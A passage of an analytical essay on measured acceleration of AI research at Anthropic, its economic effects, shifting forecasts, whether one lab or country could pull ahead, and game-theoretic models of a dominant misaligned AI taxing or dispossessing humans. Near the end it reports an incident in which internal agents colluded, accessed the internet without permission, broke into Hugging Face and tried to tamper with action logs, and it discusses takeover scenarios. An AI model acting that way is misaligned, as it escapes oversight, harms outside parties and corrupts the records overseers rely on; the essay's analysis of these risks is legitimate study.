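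The public part of the case is mostly one number, which METR calculated from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace.

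Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when the team included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks and said 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

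A point on the index does not represent a fixed amount of usefulness, so a score that rises twice as fast does not mean the models are becoming useful twice as fast. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, which many tasks in research and business lack.

The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. They thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025.

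Someone with access only to public models could easily have missed the change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models are consistent with Anthropic making a single jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise progressing at its old pace. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to believe.

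Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. Lorica reports that the team found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic cut the analysis behind that finding. This is a serious loss because the theoretical models differ on exactly these potential bottlenecks, such as shortages of chips for experiments, slow training runs and tasks that only people can do. Mowshowitz infers that the removed evidence makes a stronger case than the published evidence. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

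Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious. In August it told the public that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a confidential version of that document, the company's central estimate was just under two. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic would have told the public more by describing the speedup as roughly twofold.

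The distinction matters because Anthropic has promised extra precautions if AI speeds up its research enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes a stronger view from Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

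### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* in September, before the outside assessment appeared. In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous, but Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

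IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into 378 narrow categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation on a scale Epoch AI devised.

An AI graded the work of AI, so a systematic error in its judgement would affect the whole figure. The rise from under 1% is too large for modest errors to explain, though some of it may come from many tasks crossing the line between "collaborates" and "leads" at about the same time. The 26% could not have doubled the pace of research by itself. If Claude did that part instantly, the other 74% took as long as before and no task could replace another, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷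 0.74). The rest of any doubling would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

This kind of measurement is still probably better than asking staff how much faster they feel. In May METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on such a survey. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Experiments in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without would be more reliable, but they have become difficult to run because many developers now refuse to work without AI.

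Spending is easier to measure. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, cites OpenAI's figures for the tenth of its researchers who use coding agents most. Their use rose from about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 by the end of August. Researchers presumably find the agents useful if they use them this much, but the figure measures research inputs, not results.

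### The effect on the economy

AI has so far affected the American economy mainly through the money spent on it. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them has reached about 2.5% of US output, or roughly $840 billion a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate how the economy would have differed without the boom. The input to the model was the amount by which this spending exceeded its 2015–2022 trend. That excess had grown to 1.3% of output by the third quarter of 2026.

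The extra spending made the economy only about 0.3% larger. About three-quarters of it went on imports, mostly computers, and building a computer abroad adds nothing to American output. Higher share prices also made people richer and more willing to spend. With that effect included, output was about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. During the boom, private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of output in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

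These figures leave out any gain from people using AI to work better. Furman thinks such gains have begun but calls the signs of them "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, based on analysis done mostly in June. They find that AI use is growing rapidly among consumers and firms, but most firms use it lightly or not at all. They attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes older than generative AI.

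AI companies' sales have grown much faster than anything in the productivity figures. According to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first months of 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose. Todd left open whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it accounted for most of the revenue.

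Shareholders have already gained from the AI boom, but unevenly. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Someone who owned only the other companies became richer, but their share of the market's total value fell. These gains reflect what investors expect AI to earn, and those expectations can change long before the actual earnings are known.

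### Why faster research takes time to reach output

The gap between laboratory results and economic effects appears first among programmers, who have used AI more heavily than almost anyone else. One reader, commenting on an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa, writes that AI makes it quicker and cheaper to test product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check that it works and persuade people to use it.

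Kwa applied similar reasoning to AI laboratories, though some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions. Suppose a researcher spends twenty hours a week writing code and twenty choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, a week's work takes 22 hours, so the researcher gets through about 1.8 times as much. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could get through at most twice as much while the other work took as long as before.

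Something similar happens on a larger scale when a better AI leaves the laboratory. The company that built it has to test it before release, and may use it internally for months first. Other firms then have to buy it, learn where they can trust it and reorganise their work around it. The regulation that Yudkowsky stressed in 2021 can delay some of these firms further.

AI's effect on growth also depends on how much of the economy the affected work makes up. If AI halves the cost of work that makes up 2% of the economy, it saves about 1% of output. If businesses take three years to adopt it, the saving adds about a third of a percentage point a year to growth, which is too little to distinguish from normal fluctuations. AI research employs only thousands of people at the leading companies, so it could go ten times as fast without visibly affecting national output until somebody used the results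 elsewhere.

Weak growth figures are therefore poor evidence that AI research isn't accelerating, though they are some evidence that AI isn't yet changing ordinary work on a large scale. An investor who waits for growth figures to confirm a takeoff may have little time left to act.

### Forecasters who moved, and one who doubted

The figures from Anthropic changed some forecasts a great deal. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published "AI 2027", a detailed scenario in which AI goes from doing all of a company's coding to superintelligence within one year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later revised that figure to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts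 had barely changed.

By November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

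If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone multiplies the pace by about 1.7 (two to the power of 0.8). In their scenario, AI does not speed up research that much until five months later. So actual progress trailed the scenario on benchmarks but was ahead of it on how much AI helped researchers. Either current models are more useful in the laboratory than the scenario assumed, or the 1.7 is too high. If all developers are included, the overall speed-up is 1.4 and AI's share of it is about 1.3, which is close to what some well-informed people already expected. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

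Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind for a different reason. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. By November he thought AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were at most a couple of years away, and possibly a couple of months. Progress in mathematics had impressed him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

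Patel argues that AI research suits these models even better than mathematics does, because an AI company mostly wants to know which training recipe works, whereas mathematicians value a new concept more than another settled conjecture. Patel's example is the transformer. Its main ingredients already existed, and Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks someone could have combined them two years earlier. A system that can draw on the whole literature and run without breaks should be good at finding such combinations.

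Toby Ord objected that there was very little evidence of AIs asking powerful questions or finding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AIs solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. This reply is strong for mathematics but weaker for AI research, because checking a proof by computer costs little, whereas testing an idea about training may require an expensive experiment.

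When a reader who used AI at work every day wrote that he saw nothing like this, Patel did not claim that current models could take over office jobs. He had long argued that their poor ability to learn on the job holds them back. One can believe this and still expect AI research to speed up, because laboratories can organize their work around problems whose solutions a machine can check.

Naam wrote in late September, about six weeks before the Anthropic figures came out. He accepted that AI was already helping to improve itself, and expected faster progress than in almost any other technology. But he calculated that this feedback would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argued that each further gain takes exponentially more resources, so better AI may be needed just to keep the current pace.

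One of Naam's supporting points was that he saw no sign of acceleration, but evidence from Anthropic now suggests that there was some, at least in one company. His main argument still holds, because a single speed-up cannot show whether the loop sustains itself. If AI doubles the pace of research in the first year, raises it by half in the second, by a quarter in the third, and so on, the pace will never reach five times the original. After one year, this would look identical to a case in which the pace doubles every year, and nobody has more than about one year of data.

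People who expect an explosion can answer that the outside team has not found the bottlenecks Naam relies on in the places it looked. If they are right, the measured pace should rise well above twice its old rate over the next year, but if Naam is right, it should level off or rise only as fast as companies can add chips. Naam says that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay, thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way, which may matter more to someone planning a retirement than who is right about 2027.

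### The predictions of 2008

The earlier scorecard, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, was written about fifteen years after the debate. Some of what has happened since then is relevant to the debate's questions.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which comes first? | AI | Probably emulations | AI |
| Is Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, a promising route? | No | Yes | No |
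| Do improvements pass easily between AI projects? | Mostly not | Yes, as designs converge | Yes, unless companies keep them secret |
| What matters more? | Algorithms | Computing power and accumulated knowledge | Computing power and knowledge, with algorithms gaining |
| How does AI reach average human ability? | Probably with a jump | In many small steps | Mostly in small steps |

Yudkowsky greatly underestimated the computing power AI would need. He guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, and perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The scorecard dates the modern boom to 2012, when a team used graphics chips to train a much larger image-recognition network than before. The companies now spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres are betting that Hanson was right about computing power. However, the speed-up at Anthropic does not come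 from faster growth in training compute, so better methods may matter more from now on.

Hanson's win on sharing needs a qualification too. The scorecard cited improvements in transformers that helped with speech, images and text, and image models that people could merge by averaging their internal numbers. Anthropic's redactions confirm that ideas still transfer, since a company has no reason to hide a method its rivals couldn't use. But they also show a company keeping its discoveries to itself, which Yudkowsky thought would help a leader pull away.

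The scorecard put Hanson slightly ahead. Developments since then have narrowed his lead, because AI now does a measurable part of the work of improving AI, and as late as 2019 Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away. The economic figures give little support to either man over the other, because Yudkowsky expected ordinary growth until very late and Hanson expected the boom to begin only once machines could replace most workers cheaply.

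In 2008 Yudkowsky said that an AI that could not usefully modify itself would pass the smartest humans as smoothly as it had passed average ones. AIs have since surpassed the best humans in parts of mathematics, and no intelligence explosion has followed so far. But these systems came from laboratories where AI was already doing some of the research, so Yudkowsky could reasonably say that AI no longer meets his condition of being unable to usefully modify itself.

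## Would one company, country or AI pull far ahead?

Anthropic's rivals may be speeding up too, so a faster pace at one company does not mean it will leave the others behind. If several laboratories follow the same path a few months apart, the gap in their capabilities depends on how quickly capabilities improve along that path.

Suppose a follower always has the ability that the leader had three months earlier. If ability doubles every six months, the leader is half a doubling ahead and stays about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. The same three-month lead produces a larger gap when ability doubles faster. If ability doubles every two weeks, the leader is six and a half doublings ahead and about 90 times as capable.

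In hyperbolic growth, where each doubling takes less time than the last, the ratio of the leader's ability to the follower's keeps rising. In the simplest example, where p is 2 in the growth equation, ability is proportional to 1 divided by the time left until the curve becomes vertical. The follower always has three months longer to go than the leader.

| Leader's time left | Follower's time left | Leader's ability compared with the follower's |
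|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 15 months | 1.25 times |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 4 months | 4 times |
| 1 week | 14 weeks | 14 times |

A year before the end, the leader is only 25% ahead, a smaller lead than it would have with steady six-month doublings. Most of the gap opens in the final weeks, so a rival that waits for a large gap has almost no time to react.

A real curve would flatten at some physical limit, though, and the follower would reach that limit three months after the leader. A leader that wanted to stay dominant would have to use those months to do something its rival could not reverse, such as disabling the rival's data centres. It might also face several followers at once. If it was only twice as capable as each of four followers, they might stop it by acting together.

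### How far apart the leaders are

Epoch AI publishes index scores that give a rough idea of the gaps between companies. These were some of the leading models in May 2026:

| Developer | Model | Released in 2026 | Score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
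| Meta | Muse Spark | April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | April | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | April | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

OpenAI's Pro models had gained about five points in the roughly four months since December. At that pace, their three-point lead over Google's and Anthropic's models amounted to two to three months of progress. The score ranges overlap so much that even the order of the three companies is uncertain, and newer models have since replaced these.

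Released models don't show what a laboratory is keeping back. A better clue came in October 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic separately refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that no method can solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT in less than exponential time. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26 (The New York Times, 2026, *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science*), along with a machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, 2026, *The Exponential Time Refutation*). Anthropic (2026) wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its internal models had found the core algorithm on October 16, with no human input. The two companies are probably close together in mathematics, since their unreleased models settled the same famous question at about the same time. But this is only one problem, and they could still be further apart in AI research.

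Chinese developers are further behind. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier between 2023 and late 2025 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. In 2026 the best open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run), many of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed models.

Government testers disagree about whether Chinese models are catching up. The British AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two recent Chinese models four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for open models through most of 2025. Its American counterpart, CAISI, thinks the gap is widening. It found that DeepSeek's V4 was about as good as a GPT-5 model released eight months earlier, according to The Decoder's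 *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had described V4 as roughly level with much newer American models. V4 nearly matched them in mathematics, but it did worse in CAISI's private tests than DeepSeek's report suggested, so published benchmarks may make Chinese models look closer than they are.

The same thing happened with Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of building web pages. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the latest American models at hacking. Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* put it at least four months behind overall, and probably six. He wrote that the gap was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now". If progress has become twice as fast, a six-month lag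 now means the same gap in ability as a one-year lag did before.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound smaller than a lag in months. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) gives a difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3% in October. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open and closed models is eight points, which is about 5% of GPT-5.5's score and corresponds to four months. A gap of a few per cent can therefore mean a lag of several months. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind.

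### How followers keep up

A follower can learn a lot from what the leader publishes. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of o1, an OpenAI model that improved its answers by reasoning for longer. OpenAI announced it with a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and this alone made similar models much easier to build. DeepSeek then copied and improved on American training techniques to make its own reasoning model, R1.

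Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, and some people steal them. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and passing them to two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

Distillation lets a company copy a rival's model without breaking in. The company sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese firms of doing this on an industrial scale. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* says the advisory listed which American models each firm had targeted and how it had disguised its requests. According to CyberScoop, the firms made millions of requests, and the agencies called distillation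 the core of the firms' strategy.

The number of requests shows that the effort was large, but not how much of the firms' ability came from it. American officials said that Moonshot had distilled American models to make Kimi K3. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge and called distillation common in both countries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, doubted that abilities gained this way would last once American companies got better at detecting distillation.

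Distillation also works only on models that the follower can query. It keeps followers close to what the leader sells but doesn't help them reproduce a much better model that the leader uses only internally. GovAI warns that much of AI research could become automated without outsiders noticing. A company that stopped selling its best models would lose revenue, but its rivals could no longer train on those models' answers.

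China has many AI developers, so a single failure is less likely to remove it from the race. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts only three companies at the American frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), but dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models. The food delivery company Meituan released a model called LongCat 2.0 in June 2026, trained entirely on Chinese chips. By the end of the month, it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, an AI marketplace. Popularity also depends on price, so this doesn't show that Meituan is at the frontier, but it does show that a newcomer could still produce a useful model very late in the race.

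### What could stretch a lead

A three-month lag stays fixed only if the follower can move as fast as the leader, and a follower with fewer chips may not be able to. The legal website Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the United States' share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74% and China's at 14%.

Once AI does the research, five times as many chips can run about five times as many researchers. If the crowding exponent λ is 0.6 and each country is a single laboratory, the American laboratory makes progress about 2.7 times as fast from the same starting point. An advance that takes it a year takes the Chinese laboratory about 33 months, so an initial lag of three months grows to about two years. This calculation leaves out copying, which could greatly shorten the lag. Several rival companies also share the American chips, so none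 of them has close to a fivefold advantage over the others.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing because of American export controls. Chinese developers have tried to ease the shortage by smuggling in chips and using foreign computers remotely. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that Chinese start-ups are also short of money. According to Stanford, private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in America and $12.4 billion in China, though these figures leave out government spending.

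Automated research could also make secrets easier to keep. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argued that if AIs did all the research in a data centre, no human would need to know the important ideas, so a rival would have nobody to recruit as a spy. The commenter thought even a small country could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps only months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

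This seems right about people, but an automated laboratory's researchers are files, and a thief who copied them would take the whole research team at once. An engineer who changes jobs takes only what one person remembers. Christiano's report of unsophisticated intruders inside both OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that companies can't yet prevent such a theft. The thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen researchers, so computing power might protect a lead better than secrecy.

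### How several leaders could become one

The three leading companies are all in the same country. Shulman's doubts about leaving such a technology in private hands suggest that the US government might take over all three. They would then become one project, and the nearest independent rival would be perhaps four to nine months behind, instead of two or three. A takeover could also let the government pool the companies' chips and discoveries. The race could therefore suddenly become much less equal, even if no laboratory made a breakthrough.

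A small group might then try to take control of the government. GovAI points out that people with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade key officials. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors to cooperate, but would need far fewer of them once AIs did that work. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) count a takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. A human takeover could happen even if the AIs did exactly what their owners wanted.

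AIs with the same aims could also join forces, as in Shulman's scenario of loyal copies. GovAI describes an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents hacking tests to complete separately. The agents instead set up a makeshift message board and worked together. They got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

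These agents all belonged to one company and had similar tasks. The incident shows that AIs can cooperate even when their makers intend to keep them apart, but it is weaker evidence that AIs from rival companies would do the same. If they did, there could be far fewer independent powers than companies.

One country could also come to dominate without seizing anything. In Forethought's model, AI lets a country turn its output into more workers, who produce more output, so larger economies grow faster. A smaller economy grows as if it had started later on the same hyperbolic curve. Without trade or copying, the largest country in the model would eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output.

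Trade makes this harder. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it refused to trade, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it, so a country needs more than half of world output to pull ahead this way. Forethought thinks the leader in AI could get there, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would rise to a little over 70%. Britain's example shows that a leader can gain share quickly, but Britain started from a very small share and never came close to half of world output. The United States and its allies already produce more than half together and could try to outgrow their rivals as a bloc.

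However, no country can make everything it needs. An isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making the machines that print advanced chips. In one of Forethought's examples, a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had more than half of world output would still have more than half, and could threaten to end trade to demand better terms. If its economy was doubling every few months, it would recover quickly.

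A company would find it harder to outgrow the world. Forethought imagines one with a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and machines, while everyone else has about $400 trillion. If the company's factories and machines doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. If they doubled once a year, as Forethought estimated for the period just after human-level AI, the company would need almost nine years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought later decided faster doubling was more plausible because software might improve enormously before the company began building.

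Any of these leads could become permanent if the leader claimed something its rivals could never replace, such as most of the sun's energy. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches the Earth. A country that used a temporary lead to take most of the rest would still have it after other countries had caught up in technology. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the energy, since the others would see what was at stake.

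### What could hold a leader back

Forethought thinks copying is the strongest objection to its own argument. AI companies would have excellent designs but would need other people's factories and workers to use them, and most of those are outside the United States. For example, an American AI might teach German workers to build robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more robots in Germany. The American government could forbid companies to sell this kind of help abroad, but American companies would then lose revenue and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors.

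Who gets rich in this example depends on how many AI companies there are. If several compete to advise the German factories, the factories' owners might keep most of the gains. If there is only one, it could charge so much that most of the gains go to its shareholders, and over time it might buy the factories too. The robots would be in many countries either way, but with only one AI company, that company would own most of the wealth they produced.

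Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop them from copying it. That would be difficult for a democracy whose companies want to export, but easier for a small group that had already seized power or an alliance that extended today's chip export controls to AI itself.

Members of such an alliance would have reason to hesitate. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might prefer a rule that nobody gets left behind. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop a group united by an ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a later split.

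Rivals could also threaten to stop a runaway leader by force. GovAI warns that the prospect of a decisive lead gives other states a reason to attack, or threaten to, before it is too late. It suggests that governments say in advance whether they would attack. Data centres are large and hard to hide, so the threat is credible. Hanson similarly said that, with a year's warning, the world could destroy a dangerous AI.

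A rival would find it hard to judge when to attack a leader. On the hyperbolic curve, a leader is only 25% ahead a year before the curve turns vertical, and nobody can tell it apart from a company having a good year. A rival that attacks then may start a war over an ordinary lead, but one that waits nine months faces a leader twice as capable as itself and still pulling away. Better information about what happens inside laboratories would reduce both risks, as would defences that improve as quickly as weapons. A strike on data centres would also destroy much of what AI companies' shareholders own.

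## Would a single dominant power trade with human owners or take from them?

Suppose nobody stops the leader in time, and one AI becomes strong enough to take anything. If the AI is misaligned, it disregards what its makers and everyone else want. If it is obedient, what owners keep depends on the company, government or small group that gives the orders.

Yudkowsky expects a misaligned AI to take everything. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson accepts most of Yudkowsky's premises. He assumes an AI that is stronger than people, wants resources and doesn't care about human welfare, but argues that it would still usually do better by leaving people something.

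### Thompson's four games

The AI in Thompson's example wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. In the first game, humans still have a government that can recover stolen zinc and punish the AI, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power. The symbols below are Thompson's, and the numbers are only illustrative.

| What happens | AI's payoff | Humans' payoff |
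|---|---|---|
| The AI trades | E_a = 6 | E_h = 5 |
| The AI steals and humans do nothing | S_a = 10 | −H_h = −8 |
| The AI steals and humans punish it | −P_a = −4 | −C_h = −3 |

After a theft, humans lose 3 if they punish the AI and 8 if they don't, so they punish it. The AI expects this and trades, because it gets 6 from trading and −4 from a theft that is punished. If humans lost 9 by punishing it, they would put up with the theft, and the AI would steal. The AI obeys the law only if humans would be better off enforcing it after a theft.

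In the second game, the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong AIs control neighbouring territories. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. The game now repeats every year, and the AI can "skim", which means taking little enough that people stay. If it ever steals everything, they leave for good. The AI skims if:

d × (S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is the tonnes of zinc the AI gets in the year it steals everything, s is what it gets in each later year, and T is what it gets each year by skimming instead. The discount factor d is the value it places on a tonne next year relative to a tonne now. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI skims if d is at least two-thirds.

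This protection depends on there being a rival that takes less. Thompson suggests that a rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. The protection also depends on what people can take with them. Engineers can move to another territory, but landowners would have to leave their land behind.

In the third game, people have nowhere to go, because the AIs collude or one is far stronger than the rest. Thompson relies on the economist Mancur Olson (1993), who explained in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* why many Chinese in the 1920s preferred a warlord who taxed them heavily over roving bandits. Roving bandits take everything they find, so people have little reason to produce anything. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect more over time by taking only part of what people produce. He also gains from providing peace and public works, because they increase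 the output he can tax.

Thompson expects a dominant AI to tax people for the same reason. The same condition applies, except that T is now the yearly tax and s is low because people who have lost everything produce less. He thinks the AI would easily be patient enough, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

But an AI that expects to live forever may still be impatient. If its machines double in number every year, a tonne of zinc invested in them today is worth two tonnes next year, so a tonne that arrives next year is worth only half a tonne now. That makes d 0.5, and the AI steals. The faster its economy grows, the less a steady tax on humans is worth to it, and tax revenue would keep up only if human output also grew very quickly.

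Even a patient ruler would leave people much poorer. Olson's ruler sets the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Suppose people produce 100 tonnes with no tax, and one tonne less for every percentage point of tax. The ruler collects the most at a tax rate of 50%, when people produce 50 tonnes and keep 25.

The argument also protects producers much better than owners, which is a serious gap for anyone who hopes to live on shares or rent. Unpaid miners will stop digging, but a mine holds just as much zinc after its owner loses title to it, so a ruler could seize the mine and keep paying the miners. Human rulers have had some reason not to do this, because owners who fear seizure stop saving and investing. An AI that saves and invests for itself doesn't need owners to do so.

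A patient ruler might also prefer to keep its subjects poor. *When is a State Predatory?* (Robinson, 2001) describes a ruling group that can build infrastructure to increase output, but the same infrastructure makes it easier for opponents to organise and take power. Rulers who value the future more also fear losing their position more, so patience can make them build less. Natural resources strengthen this effect, because they make power more valuable whether or not the country develops. An AI that got most of its income from its own machines would be in a similar position, and might want to keep people too poor to build a rival.

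In the fourth game, the AI has only one chance to take anything. This could happen if many AIs had weak claims to the same zinc, so that none could count on future taxes. Humans now move first and choose whether to produce a large surplus or only what they need to live. The AI steals any surplus. If humans produce only what they need, there is little to steal, and the AI can get more only by paying in advance. Thompson adapted this game from Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

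Suppose the zinc is worth 50 to the AI on delivery, and ignoring humans and looking elsewhere is worth 30. It pays in advance if its discount factor is at least 0.6. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone, and they live at subsistence level.

In Thompson's second and third games, the AI gains more by robbing impoverished people than by trading with productive ones, but in the fourth it gains less. If it still gained more by robbery in the fourth, it would take even the subsistence zinc and pay for nothing. The threat to withhold output also protects only what people have not yet made. Land, houses and factories already exist, so their owners could at most threaten to destroy them.

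Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is short-sighted. He treats slavery as a variant of the third game, in which the AI owns people's output but leaves them enough to stay productive.

### When the land is worth more than the people on it

The last three games work only if the AI values what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption in a footnote with the theory of comparative advantage, which shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. He writes that an AI might mine zinc better than people do but have even better uses for its computing power, such as designing nanomachines.

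*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the theory of comparative advantage shows who should do which task, but not that the pay will be enough to live on. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth...*, adds that the theory assumes everyone continues to exist. It compares ways of dividing work between two countries and leaves out the option of one seizing the other's land. Europeans could have traded with Native Americans, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade.

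Suppose people in a mining town can still pay 40 tonnes a year in tax. If the AI removed them, its machines could use the town's land, water and electricity to produce 200 tonnes a year. The AI would also get the 100 tonnes it stole in the first year. Since s is now 200, Thompson's condition becomes d × (100 − 200) ≥ 60. The left side is negative for every possible d, so the AI takes the town however patient it is.

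Removing people and rebuilding the town might take a lot of resources. If it takes the equivalent of 500 tonnes at the start, the AI's choice again depends on its patience, but this time greater patience favors removing people.

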